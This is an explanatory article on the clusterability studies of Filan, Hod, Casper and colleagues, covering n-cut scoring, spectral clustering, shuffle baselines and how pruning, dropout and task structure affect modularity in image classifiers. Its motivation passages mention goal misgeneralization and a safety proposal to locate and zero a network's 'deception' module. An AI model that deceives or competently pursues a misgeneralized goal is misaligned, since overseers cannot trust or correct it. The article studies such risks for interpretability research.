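# Are trained neural networks modular? The clusterability studies of Filan and colleagues

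## What were the studies looking for, and how did they measure it?

Clusterability is the degree to which a neural network's weights divide its neurons into groups, with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. Between 2020 and 2022, Daniel Filan, Shlomi Hod, Stephen Casper and others at or linked to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, measured clusterability in networks that classify images. They wanted to know whether ordinary training produces such groups without being designed to, and later whether the groups perform distinct functions.

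A neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes on the result, usually after replacing negative values with zero. Training gradually adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples.

In a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. The MLPs in these studies are mostly small. They take a 28-by-28-pixel image, such as a handwritten digit, pass it through four hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 256 neurons each, and output ten scores, one per class. Even a network this small has almost 400,000 weights. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters, often three pixels by three, over the image. Each filter's output is called a channel, and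 the studies treat each channel as one neuron.

### The case for looking

Nobody chooses these weights by hand, and a large network has too many to read one at a time. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that includes much of this work, Filan (2024) writes that the largest networks have trillions of parameters, with single neurons that connect to more than 10,000 others.

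A modular network would be easier to understand, because an engineer could work out what each module does, one at a time, and then how they fit together. Without modularity, an engineer could understand each component only by considering a large fraction of the others. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) give this as a reason to want modularity in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, and note that modularity is common in both biological and engineered systems.

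The thesis adds a more specific aim, which starts from two pictures of deep learning in a 2016 textbook. In the first, neurons represent features that a person would recognize: edges in the first layer, then corners and contours, then parts of objects. In the second, the network is a multi-step computer program, and each layer holds the state of the memory after another round of instructions. Some of that state may be bookkeeping, like a counter or a pointer, unrelated to the image's content. Filan leans towards the program picture and is somewhat suspicious of the other.

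Reading a network as a program means finding its subroutines, and there was no agreed way to do that automatically. Researchers had found some by hand, such as the well-known car detector that combines the outputs of window, car-body and wheel detectors. That work is slow, so a method that proposed candidate subroutines from the weights alone would be worth having even if many of its proposals were useless.

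A worry about safety motivated this work. In the post *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, Filan hoped that understanding AI systems would act as a "filter" that keeps dangerous ones from being deployed. The thesis identifies the particular danger as goal misgeneralization, in which a system behaves well in training but competently pursues a different goal in new surroundings. In a mild case, an agent is trained to reach an object that is always in the same place, and when somebody moves the object, the agent still goes to the old place. Observing the agent in training can't show which goal it learned, but understanding its internal computation might.

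The clustering work was far from delivering that. The first paper in the series, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), warns that it gives "almost no understanding of the specific function of 'modules'" and does not let anyone infer how a network will behave. Filan and colleagues feared that a method offering a little transparency might be mistaken for one offering a lot, and so create false confidence in a system's safety.

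### From "modular" to "clusterable"

Filan, Hod, Cody Wild, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell released that first paper in March 2020, and its acknowledgments thank Casper for advice during the writing. Casper became an author with *Clusterability in Neural Networks* in March 2021, which extended the measurements from MLPs to CNNs. CHAI described the six authors as CHAI researchers and former interns. In October 2021 the same six turned to function in Hod, Casper and colleagues (2021), first titled *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks*. Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, combined the two lines of work in a workshop paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Filan's thesis followed in 2024.

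The studies' terminology changed over time. In 2020, Filan and colleagues used "clusterable" and "modular" more or less interchangeably, and called each group of neurons a module. By March 2021 the title had only "clusterability", which the text described as a graph-theoretic analog to modularity. Hod and colleagues then returned to "modular" but used it more strictly, requiring that parts of the network perform some comprehensible subtask that matters to the overall task. The 2022 paper calls that property local specialization.

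The change affects how to read the results, because Filan splits modularity into structural separation and functional specialization, and measuring weights alone can only provide evidence about the first. A network could separate neatly into groups of neurons with no function a person would recognize. The evidence for the phrase "surprisingly modular" in the 2020 paper's title is therefore mostly evidence of what the later papers call clusterability, plus some exploratory tests of what happens when groups of neurons stop working.

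### Turning a network into a graph

The method first treats the network as a graph, ignoring what the network computes. A graph is a set of points (nodes) and links between them (edges), and here each edge has a number for its strength.

For an MLP, every neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the output scores. Two neurons in adjacent layers share an edge, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. Weights of −0.9 and 0.9 count the same, because the edge records how strongly one neuron influences the other but not the sign of that influence. The graph leaves out the biases. Some networks in the studies were pruned, which means the smallest weights were deleted late in training until 90% were gone. Pruning can leave a neuron with no connections, and Filan and colleagues ignore such neurons because they no longer play any part in the network.

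In a CNN, the link between two channels is a small grid of numbers instead of a single weight, so the grid has to be reduced to one number. Filan and colleagues use its L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. They also tried the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and found essentially similar results. The graph includes only the channels of the hidden convolutional layers, not the input layer or the fully connected layers at the end. Many CNNs also rescale each channel between layers, a step known as batch normalization. Filan and colleagues multiply and divide the weights by the same factors so that the edges reflect the connections as the network uses them.

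No edge joins two neurons in the same layer, so a cluster within one layer has no internal connections and counts as the worst possible cluster. Good clusters have to extend from one layer to the next.

The measurement uses only the network's weights. Because it is made without using the data, activations or outputs, it takes little compute and doesn't depend on the choice of test images, but it also cannot show what a cluster is for.

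### Scoring a partition

Suppose someone has divided the neurons into k clusters, with each neuron in exactly one of them. The score for this partition is the normalized cut, or n-cut, which Shi and Malik introduced in 2000 for dividing up images. It takes three definitions:

- The degree of a neuron is the sum of the strengths of all its edges.
- The volume of a cluster, vol(X), is the sum of the degrees of its neurons.
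- The cut of a cluster, W(X, rest), is the total strength of the edges that run from inside the cluster to outside it.

The n-cut then adds up, over all clusters, the share of each cluster's volume that leaves it:

n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + W(X₂, rest)/vol(X₂) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ)

Each term lies between 0 (nothing leaves) and 1 (everything does), so the n-cut lies between 0 and k. Lower means more clusterable.

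Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden neurons, c and d. The weights a–c and b–d are 0.9, and the weights a–d and b–c are 0.1, so every neuron has degree 1. If we group a with c and b with d, each cluster has volume 2, and the edges leaving it have a total weight of 0.2. The n-cut is therefore 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2.

Now shuffle the same four weights so that both 0.9s belong to a and both 0.1s to b. The degree of a rises to 1.8, that of b falls to 0.2, and c and d stay at 1. No division into two is any good now, as going through all of them shows:

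| Partition into two clusters | n-cut, original weights | n-cut, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| {a, c} and {b, d} | 0.20 | 1.19 |
| {a, d} and {b, c} | 1.80 | 1.19 |
| {a, b} and {c, d} | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| a alone, the others together | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| b alone, the others together | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| c or d alone, the others together | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The best available score is about 1.05, from isolating b. This cuts edges with a total weight of only 0.2, the same as the good partition of the original network, but it scores worse because the n-cut divides each cluster's cut weight by its volume. Those edges are all that b has, so b's term is 0.2/0.2 = 1. Without the division by volume, the best-scoring way to split most networks would be to isolate one weakly connected neuron. In the {a, b} and {c, d} row, the clusters follow the layers, so every edge runs between clusters and the n-cut reaches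 its maximum of 2.

Dividing the n-cut by k gives a number that is easier to picture. If you pick a cluster at random, then pick one of its neurons' connections with probability proportional to its weight, n-cut/k is the probability that the connection leads out of the cluster. This is roughly the share of edge weight that crosses cluster boundaries, but not exactly, because small clusters count as much as large ones. It is 0.2/2, or 10%, in the original toy network and about 53% in the shuffled one.

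For real networks the shares are much higher. An untrained MLP of the standard size has an n-cut between 10.2 and 10.4 with 12 clusters, so 85 to 87% of the weight crosses a boundary. Assigning neurons to the 12 clusters at random would give about 92%. Even a network with random weights therefore looks slightly clustered once an algorithm has searched it for clusters, which is one reason a raw n-cut means little without a comparison.

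The n-cut doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights, but it can change when the weights around a single neuron are rescaled. If a neuron passes on positive sums and turns negative ones into zero, doubling its incoming weights and its bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network computing the same function. But the edges around that neuron have changed, so the n-cut may change too. When Filan and colleagues trained some networks specifically to be clusterable, they fixed the scale of each neuron's weights to make sure that the resulting clusterability was meaningful.

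### Finding the clusters

There are only seven ways to divide the toy network in two, but a real network has far too many partitions to try them all. Finding the one with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large graphs. The studies therefore use spectral clustering, a standard way to find an approximate solution.

The algorithm puts the edge strengths in a square table A, with a row and a column for each neuron, and the neurons' degrees on the diagonal of a second table, D, that is zero everywhere else. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A, and the normalized Laplacian is D⁻¹L. The algorithm then computes the k eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and when the eigenvalue is small, strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers. The k eigenvectors give each neuron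 k coordinates, so strongly connected neurons tend to lie close together in k-dimensional space. K-means, a common algorithm for finding clumps of points, then sorts the neurons into k clusters.

In the original toy network, the first eigenvector assigns the same number to all four neurons, so it doesn't separate them. The second assigns 1 to a and c and −1 to b and d, and k-means easily recovers the correct clusters from these values.

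On larger graphs, the procedure finds a good partition but is not guaranteed to find the best one. The n-cut reported for a network is the n-cut of the partition the algorithm found, so it also depends a little on how well the algorithm did. K-means starts from random positions, and its clusters were less stable from run to run on the largest networks, so the researchers raised the number of starts for those networks from 10 to 100.

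The researchers also had to choose k, the number of clusters. The 2020 paper used 4, a compromise between dividing the network too simply and requiring too much computation, and the 2021 paper used 12. Scores at different k are not comparable. An untrained MLP scores 2.3 to 2.45 with 4 clusters and more than 10 with 12. In MLPs trained on the two simplest datasets, the comparisons between trained networks and their shuffles were similar for 4, 7, 10 and 12 clusters, but the effect vanished with 2. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for any k that is neither very small nor close to the number of neurons.

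The n-cut is known to be misleadingly low in some networks where a few tiny groups of neurons are almost disconnected from the rest. The algorithm can make each of these groups a cluster and put all the other neurons in one giant cluster. Hardly any weight then crosses between clusters, so the n-cut is close to zero even though most of the network has not split up. This happened occasionally with L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights during training. Filan and colleagues retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero. They had a sound reason, but they discarded some runs after seeing the score.

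### Comparing a network with its own shuffles

*Absolute clusterability* is how low a network's n-cut is, either on its own or compared with that of untrained networks. This measure can be misleading because uneven weights can make a graph more clusterable however they are arranged. Training changes the mix of large and small weights, and pruning sets most of them to zero.

The toy network shows this too. If all four weights were 0.5, the best possible n-cut would be 1.0. Two weights of 0.9 and two of 0.1 can be arranged in six ways. Two of these arrangements have a best n-cut of 0.2 and the other four have 1.05, for an average of 0.77. So placing uneven weights at random gives a lower n-cut on average than the even network has, without any learning.

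*Relative clusterability* removes this effect. For each trained MLP, Filan and colleagues make copies in which they randomly shuffle the weights within each layer, so every layer keeps the same number of zeros. For CNNs they shuffle the edge strengths between channels, which is equivalent to moving whole filter slices while leaving each slice intact. They run the clustering algorithm on every shuffled copy and compare its n-cut with that of the trained network. If the trained network's n-cut is lower than those of nearly all its shuffled copies, the difference must come from how training arranged the weights. Other researchers had grouped neurons into modules, but according to Filan and colleagues, the earlier papers they reviewed had not shown that trained networks were more modular than untrained ones or than networks with the same weights in each layer.

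One of the two statistics used for the comparison is a one-sided p-value, which estimates how often a shuffle would score as low as the trained network or lower. It is the number of such shuffles plus one, divided by the total number of shuffles plus one, so it can never be zero. The 2021 paper used 50 shuffles, so its minimum p-value is 1/51, and "p < 0.02" means that the trained network scored lower than all 50 shuffles. The 2020 paper used 320 shuffles for each network, so its minimum is about 0.003.

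The Z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the network's n-cut lies above or below the average of its shuffles. For the toy network it is only −1.4, and a third of all arrangements have an equally low n-cut, so a network of four neurons is too small to give a significant result. For a typical pruned MLP, the n-cuts of the shuffles have a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so a network whose n-cut is 0.3 below their average has a Z-score of about −10. Yet with 12 clusters, a difference of 0.3 corresponds to just 2.5 percentage points of edge weight crossing the cluster boundaries.

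A network can therefore have a very low p-value but only a little modular structure. In the 2020 paper, many of the trained networks were more clusterable than all 320 of their shuffled versions, yet Filan and colleagues described their trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

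## Are trained networks more clusterable than random ones?

Many trained networks are more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves, but some are less so, and the outcome depends heavily on the training method. The first results were already mixed. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports on MLPs trained on standard small-image datasets, including Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (color photographs of animals and vehicles). The researchers trained 10 networks in each condition, pruned them, and compared each with 320 shuffled versions of itself.

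All 10 Fashion-MNIST networks were more clusterable (had a lower n-cut) than every one of their shuffles. Of the 10 CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout, only one was, and five were less clusterable than all 320 of their shuffles. These results are too lopsided to be chance, so training had arranged the weights in those five networks in a way that made them less clusterable.

### The training conditions

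The 2021 experiments varied the training more systematically. The researchers trained MLPs on either MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or Fashion-MNIST, and they trained five networks in each condition.

The researchers trained the networks for 20 passes through the data, then pruned them over another 20, raising the share of deleted weights from 50% to 90% while the remaining weights kept adjusting. They borrowed the idea from biology, where pressure to keep connections few is a plausible cause of modularity. An ordinary MLP is under no such pressure because its training does not penalize connections.

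Dropout randomly switches off neurons during training, each with a probability of one half in these MLPs. This keeps the network from depending on any single neuron, which reduces overfitting (learning the quirks of the training examples instead of patterns that carry over to new ones).

L1 and L2 regularization add a penalty for large weights to the error that training is meant to reduce. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, so it pushes a small weight towards zero as hard as a large one, and many weights end up close to zero. The L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' squares, so it pushes small weights towards zero very little compared with large ones.

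The researchers repeated the experiments on a small CNN with three convolutional layers of 64 channels each, and on a version of VGG-16, a much deeper CNN, trained on CIFAR-10. They also downloaded six networks that other people had trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. These belonged to the VGG, ResNet and Inception families of CNN. All the networks learned their tasks. For example, the MLPs classified about 98% of MNIST test images correctly, and the VGG networks classified 86 to 91% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

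### Which networks beat their shuffles

The table lists some of the n-cuts that Filan and colleagues measured with 12 clusters. The last column divides each n-cut by 12 to give roughly the share of edge weight that crosses cluster boundaries.

| Network and data | Training | Trained n-cut | Shuffle mean | Weight crossing boundaries, trained v. shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | no pruning | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% v. 85% |
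| MLP, MNIST | dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% v. 77% |
| MLP, MNIST | L1 and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 84% v. 23% |
| Small CNN, MNIST | pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 87% v. 84% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | no regularization | 8.19 | 3.82 | 68% v. 32% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 53% v. 67% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | downloaded | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% v. 68% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | downloaded | 4.125 | 4.185 | 34% v. 35% |

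The claim is best supported for MLPs trained without L1 or L2 regularization. Pruned or not, these networks were reliably more clusterable than their shuffled versions. Dropout strengthened the effect, lowering the average n-cut from 8.88 to 8.35 among pruned MNIST networks. All six ImageNet networks were also more clusterable than their shuffled versions.

But the pruned MLPs with L1 regularization, the pruned small CNNs and the VGG networks without regularization were all less clusterable than their shuffles, two of them by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10, the VGG networks were typically no more clusterable than their shuffles unless training included both dropout and pruning. Filan notes in the thesis that dropout is standard and pruning is not, so the favorable VGG result comes from an unusual way of training.

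Whether training made the pruned small CNNs more clusterable depends on the comparison. Untrained networks of the same design have n-cuts between 10.90 and 10.95, so the trained networks, at 10.46, are more clusterable than untrained ones. But the same trained weights in random order have an n-cut of 10.03. Training produced a mix of weights that tends to form clusters, but arranged them into weaker clusters than a random arrangement would.

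### Significant, but how large?

In announcing the 2021 paper, CHAI described networks trained with pruning and dropout, and CNNs trained on ImageNet, as "significantly more clusterable" than random networks in many conditions. This is correct in the statistical sense. For the pruned MLPs with dropout, the gap between trained networks and shuffles is 0.90, or about 30 standard deviations.

The clustering in those MLPs is modest, though. About 70% of their edge weight still crosses cluster boundaries, compared with 77% in the shuffled networks. An engineer who hoped to study one cluster at a time would find that most of its connections lead to other clusters.

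ResNet-50 is a more extreme case. Its n-cut is about 1.4% below the average for its shuffles, a difference of half a percentage point in the share of weight that crosses cluster boundaries. The test can detect such a small gap because shuffles of such a large network all have nearly the same n-cut.

ResNet-50 also has by far the lowest trained n-cut in the table, but a deep network can get a low n-cut from its depth alone. In a hypothetical network of 48 identical layers, cut into 12 blocks of four layers each, a block in the middle has three sets of connections inside it and one set at each end. Inside connections count twice towards the block's volume, once for each neuron they join, so the connections leaving the block make up only two parts in eight, or 25%, of its volume. This requires no specialization and holds even if the weights are completely random. ResNet-50's shuffles have n-cuts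 almost as low as the trained network's.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, raised this problem in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research digest. Shah wondered whether bigger models look more modular only because they offer more chances to find good cuts, and found ResNet-50's score hard to interpret, partly because the clustering algorithm was less stable on the ImageNet networks. Comparing a network with its shuffles answers part of the worry, since they have the same depth and width, but the difference in scores is very small, even when the network's own score looks impressive. Shah also asked what would happen with hundreds or thousands of clusters instead of 12. That scale seems more natural for a network with thousands of channels, if its modules are anything like the subroutines of a program.

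Casper and colleagues later described image-classification networks up to ImageNet scale as "often highly clusterable". "Highly" is hard to reconcile with the 2021 figures, which "detectably" would describe better.

The size of the effect matters for any practical use of clusters. One AI safety proposal cited the MLP results as evidence that modules emerge in training. It suggested that if these modules match functions, researchers might find the one responsible for deception, for example, and set its weights to zero, even if they couldn't read the network's individual thoughts. The proposal acknowledged that the evidence for matching functions was mixed. In the discussion of the proposal, a reader asked whether a fall in n-cut from about 11 to 8 was really significant. With 12 clusters, that fall would reduce the share of weight crossing cluster boundaries from 92% to 67%. This is a real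 change, but deleting a cluster with two-thirds of its weight leading outside would still disturb much of the network, whatever the cluster's own function.

### Why the effect disappears with two clusters

The tests with other numbers of clusters used 10 pruned MLPs per condition and 320 shuffles for each. For MNIST networks with dropout, the gap in boundary-crossing weight was about 7 percentage points with 10 or 7 clusters and 5 points with 4. With 2 clusters, none of the 40 networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST was significantly clusterable, and their average n-cuts equaled or slightly exceeded those of the shuffles.

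Filan and colleagues don't explain this exception, but the shape of the network suggests a reason. With 784 input pixels and only 256 neurons in each hidden layer, these MLPs have about half of all their connections between the input and the first hidden layer. Suppose the surviving weights are of similar average size throughout. Cutting the network straight across, between the first and second hidden layers, then gives an n-cut of about 0.34:

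- The front part (the input and the first hidden layer) sends about 14% of its volume across the cut.
- The back part (everything else) sends about 20%.

The measured averages were between 0.31 and 0.33, so the algorithm was probably finding something close to this cut. If so, the test had almost no chance of detecting an effect. Shuffling moves weights within a layer but doesn't change the total weight between one layer and the next, so a cut straight across the network scores the same in every shuffle. On this reading, the failure with two clusters shows that the algorithm can return a division that follows the architecture and has nothing to do with learning, but it isn't evidence against clusters that run from layer to layer.

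### Tiny groups and misleading scores

Filan and colleagues retrained the L2-regularized networks in which a few tiny groups had pushed the n-cut close to zero. This worked against the paper's thesis, because the discarded runs were the ones that looked most clusterable. It didn't affect the main MLP results, which come from networks trained without L1 or L2 regularization.

The shuffles are a bigger concern. The shuffled L1 networks average 2.72, which is surprisingly low for random arrangements of weights, and tiny groups are again the likely cause. L1 regularization leaves a few large weights among many negligible ones. When these weights are shuffled, some large ones will join two neurons that have no other sizable connection, and each such pair forms an almost perfect cluster. Training is less likely to leave such pairs, because a strong signal into a hidden neuron is useless unless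 another strong weight passes it on.

If that is what happened, the researchers removed the artifact from the trained networks but not from the shuffles, which makes the comparison unfair to the trained networks. The L1 row would then be weak evidence that those networks are unusually tangled. The same may be true of the VGG networks without regularization, whose shuffles average 3.82. Publishing the cluster sizes next to the n-cuts, or setting a minimum cluster size, would help to settle the question. The artifact is a less plausible explanation for the pruned small CNNs, because their shuffles have an unremarkable average of 10.03.

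### Would a stricter baseline change the answer?

Shuffling a layer's weights erases differences in total connection strength between neurons, as well as any clusters. Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black in almost every example, which means their value is zero. A weight has no effect on the output when its input is zero, so the data rarely produce a gradient that would change the weights on these pixels. Pixels in the middle are often nonzero. After training, some inputs should therefore have much stronger connections overall than others, and a shuffle spreads that strength almost evenly.

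A trained network can therefore differ from its shuffles even if its weights don't group particular neurons together. In the four-neuron example, when both strong weights belong to input a, that input connects equally strongly to both hidden neurons, and the other input is weak. The neurons don't form groups, yet the network looks less clusterable than its average shuffle, with a best n-cut of 1.05 against 0.77.

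Pruning could push the score the other way. A pixel left with a single connection can always join the cluster of the neuron it connects to, and then none of its weight crosses a boundary. A network with many such pixels would look more clusterable for this reason alone. So we can't tell in advance whether uneven strengths make the trained networks look more or less clusterable. A stricter baseline, of a kind network scientists often use, would rearrange the weights while keeping each neuron's total strength about the same.

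In one test, Filan and colleagues took representative pruned MLPs, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with and without dropout, and shuffled only the weights that had survived pruning. This rearranged the weights among the existing connections, so every neuron stayed connected to the same neurons. The trained networks were still more clusterable than the shuffled ones. So uneven numbers of connections can't explain the whole effect in those networks, though uneven strengths might still explain some of it.

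### Does pruning create the clusters?

The same test bears on an objection that a contributor named Zach raised when summarizing the 2021 paper for the Alignment Newsletter. Zach praised the design of the experiments but thought the results were strong for pruned networks and much less so for CNNs. Zach added that pruning is not common practice and that it seems one could define pruning in terms of clusterability. If deleting connections more or less amounts to making clusters, we should expect to find clusters afterwards.

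One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that a graph can lose most of its edges without becoming clusterable. Expander graphs, for example, are sparse, yet every sizable group of nodes has many links to the rest. The author conceded that these graphs don't have the layout of a neural network, but also argued more directly that shuffling a pruned network produces a randomly pruned one, and that the trained networks are more clusterable than the shuffled ones.

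That reply is sound, but Zach's objection also has some force. Untrained MLPs have n-cuts of about 10.3. Pruned MNIST networks trained with dropout average 8.35, and shuffling their weights raises the average to 9.25. Roughly half of the fall from 10.3 to 8.35 therefore comes from having a different mix of weights, most of them zero, whatever their order, and the other half depends on where the weights are.

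Pruning also contributes to this second half. Shuffles that preserved which neurons were connected were more clusterable than ordinary shuffles, and much more so with dropout. Clusterability therefore depends on which weights pruning deletes, as well as how many. Which weights it deletes depends on what the network has learned, because pruning removes the weights that training left smallest. Pruned networks that had failed to learn a set of random labels were no more clusterable than their shuffles.

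## What makes a network more or less clusterable?

Training changes a network's weights whether or not the network learns anything, so clusters could be a side effect of many small adjustments. To test this, Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on images with random pixel values and random labels from 0 to 9, so a network could succeed only by memorizing each example.

With 60,000 such images, the networks labeled 10% of the training images correctly, no better than guessing. Before pruning, their n-cuts were about 10.3, the same as in untrained networks. After pruning, the networks without dropout had an average n-cut of 9.34, compared with 9.33 for their shuffled versions, and none of the 10 was significantly clusterable. Training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 made no difference.

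The researchers then cut the set to 3,000 images and trained for 100 passes without pruning and 100 with it. Without dropout, the networks memorized every label, and all 10 were more clusterable than all of their shuffles. Their average n-cut was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for the shuffles. Because the dataset was small, these networks received only about a quarter as many weight updates as the ones that failed in the first experiment, so longer training can't explain the difference. With dropout, which made memorizing much harder, only six of 10 networks were significantly clusterable.

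So clusters come from learning and not from weight updates as such. But the memorizing networks weaken the case that clusters correspond to meaningful sub-tasks. Random images have no strokes or shapes for a cluster to specialize in, yet the gap between these networks and their shuffles (0.41) was larger than the gap for MNIST networks trained without dropout (0.30). Random images also have no dark borders, so the uneven pixel strengths that complicate the MNIST comparison are unlikely to explain the larger gap.

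The networks that failed to learn also show the effect of pruning without learning. Deleting 90% of their weights lowered the n-cut by about one, no more than deleting weights at random would have. But in networks that had learned, both the connections left after pruning and the arrangement of weights among them increased clusterability.

### Tasks that come apart

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things independently. They designed tasks that a network could split up and compared them with similar tasks where splitting would be less useful.

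In the "halves" datasets, each picture contains two MNIST digits side by side, squeezed to fit the usual 28 by 28 pixels. In one version the two digits always match, and the label is that digit. In the other they are chosen independently, and the label is the last digit of their sum, so a 7 next to a 6 has the label 3. A network could use some neurons for the left digit and others for the right, then combine the results near the output. The researchers built the same pair of datasets from Fashion-MNIST, with each clothing class's number in place of the digit.

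In another task, which used no images, the network received two numbers, x and y, and had to output the values of 512 polynomials. Each polynomial is a sum of some of the nine terms 1, x, y, xy, x², y², x²y, xy² and x²y². Every term appears in 256 of the polynomials, so the efficient solution is to compute each term once and reuse it.

The table gives results for pruned MLPs, with an ordinary MNIST network and the two noise experiments for comparison. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between shuffled and trained networks in the share of weight that crosses cluster boundaries.

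| Task | Trained n-cut | Shuffle mean | Gap | Networks that beat all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, not learned | 9.34 | 9.33 | −0.1 | 0 of 10 |
| Random labels, memorized | 8.75 | 9.15 | 3.4 | 10 of 10 |
| MNIST, no dropout | 8.88 | 9.18 | 2.5 | 5 of 5 |
| MNIST halves, matching | 8.92 | 9.04 | 0.9 | 3 of 5 |
| MNIST halves, different | 8.46 | 9.18 | 6.0 | 5 of 5 |
| Fashion halves, matching | 8.45 | 8.80 | 2.9 | 4 of 5 |
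| Fashion halves, different | 8.64 | 9.05 | 3.4 | 5 of 5 |
| Polynomials | 8.01 | 9.30 | 10.8 | 5 of 5 |

The digit results support the hypothesis well, but the clothing results barely do, because the gap is only slightly larger when the two items differ, and the n-cut itself is higher. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Networks scored about 99% on matching digits and 92 to 94% on different ones, so part of the effect could come from having more to learn. A more direct test would check whether the clusters correspond to the left and right halves of the picture, which the n-cut doesn't measure.

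The polynomial networks have a larger gap than any of the MLPs trained on ordinary images, with or without dropout. This is the best evidence that a task with reusable parts makes a network more clusterable.

For CNNs, the researchers put the two images in separate input channels, like the color channels of a photograph, because a CNN applies the same filters everywhere in an image and would treat two images placed side by side alike. Networks that had to add two different digits or clothing classes were somewhat more clusterable than those given matching ones. But after pruning, no network was more clusterable than all of its shuffled versions. The CNN graphs leave out the input layer, so the measurement excludes the connections where the two images would be easiest to tell apart.

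One experiment went against the hypothesis. The researchers mixed MNIST with LINES, a dataset of images labeled with the number of white vertical lines they contain. If regions of a network specialize in different kinds of input, a network trained on the mixture should have a lower n-cut than a network trained on either dataset alone. Instead, the n-cuts for the mixtures fell in between. Without dropout, the average was 7.36 for LINES, 8.88 for MNIST, and 7.96 for a mixture. It rose to 8.26 when digits and lines had separate classes, which should have made the network easier to split. Filan and colleagues caution that LINES is very artificial, and that networks trained on it with dropout classified only 30% of test images correctly.

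The two sets of results may be compatible. To add two digits, a network must process both at once, and signals about one can interfere with signals about the other. A network trained on the mixture receives either a digit or some lines, never both, so it can use the same stroke detectors for each without interference. On this reading, clusters depend on how many computations a network has to run in parallel, and varied inputs alone are not enough to produce them.

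Even when a task separates completely into independent parts, the trained network's weights may not show the separation. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) found in *Neural Sculpting* that ordinary training of networks with two or more hidden layers didn't reproduce the known structure of a simple logical task with two independent halves. The structure appeared when they repeatedly pruned whole neurons and then single connections, as far as accuracy allowed. With the same pruning, networks that had to classify two digits split into two fully separate modules in 33 of 36 trials.

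### Noise and weight penalties

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) offer an explanation for this in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. They trained small networks with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depended on just one input. The obvious solution is four parallel channels, but a network can also mix the inputs in its early layers and unmix them later, and far more solutions are of this second kind. Networks trained without noise ended up mixing the inputs.

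Adding random noise to the neurons during training produced four clean groups only when the noise grew with each neuron's activity. Noise of a fixed size had no effect. Qian and colleagues show that, in a network with one hidden layer, fixed noise acts like an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights. The sum of squared weights can stay the same when signals mix, so an L2 penalty does not push the network to keep them apart.

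This fits the results for dropout. Dropout removes a neuron's whole output, so the disturbance is larger when the neuron is more active. This is the kind of noise that produced groups. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) also reports that dropout greatly increased modularity, while weight penalties had modest effects. Its measure groups neurons by their responses and their influence on the output, so the effect of dropout doesn't depend on the n-cut.

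The effect of L1 regularization is less clear. It left the image-classifying MLPs less clusterable than their shuffles, possibly because of tiny groups in the shuffles. On the polynomials, all five pruned networks with L1 regularization were more clusterable than all their shuffles, with an average n-cut of 6.67 against 8.47, but they fitted the polynomials much less accurately than networks without it.

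Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, also found that L1 helped when one network had to compute several functions. Their MLPs learned five functions of the same two binary numbers, such as a + b, ab and a(a + b). The researchers removed each weight in turn to see which functions it affected, then scored how far the important weights concentrated on a single function. In the last hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong L1 penalty, while the functions still largely shared the first layer. An L2 penalty of the same nominal strength gave larger and less selective groups of weights.

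These scores measure what the weights do, and weights that serve one function need not form a cluster in the graph. Still, together with the polynomial results, the scores make it hard to argue that L1 regularization makes networks less modular in general.

### Building clusters in

If ordinary training produces only weak clusters, researchers may be able to induce stronger ones. Filan and colleagues tried two ways of doing so without changing the network's architecture.

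The first adds a penalty to the training error, based on the eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian. If a graph consists of k unconnected pieces, its k smallest eigenvalues are zero, and if the pieces are almost unconnected, those eigenvalues are close to zero. In the four-neuron example, the second-smallest eigenvalue is 0.2 with the original weights and 1 with the shuffled ones. Lowering these eigenvalues should therefore make the network easier to divide into weakly connected groups of neurons.

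Gradient descent can do this because distinct eigenvalues change smoothly with the weights. For a symmetric version of the Laplacian with the same eigenvalues, the derivative of an eigenvalue with respect to the entry in row i and column j is uᵢuⱼ, where u is the corresponding eigenvector, scaled to length 1. The chain rule then gives the derivative with respect to each weight.

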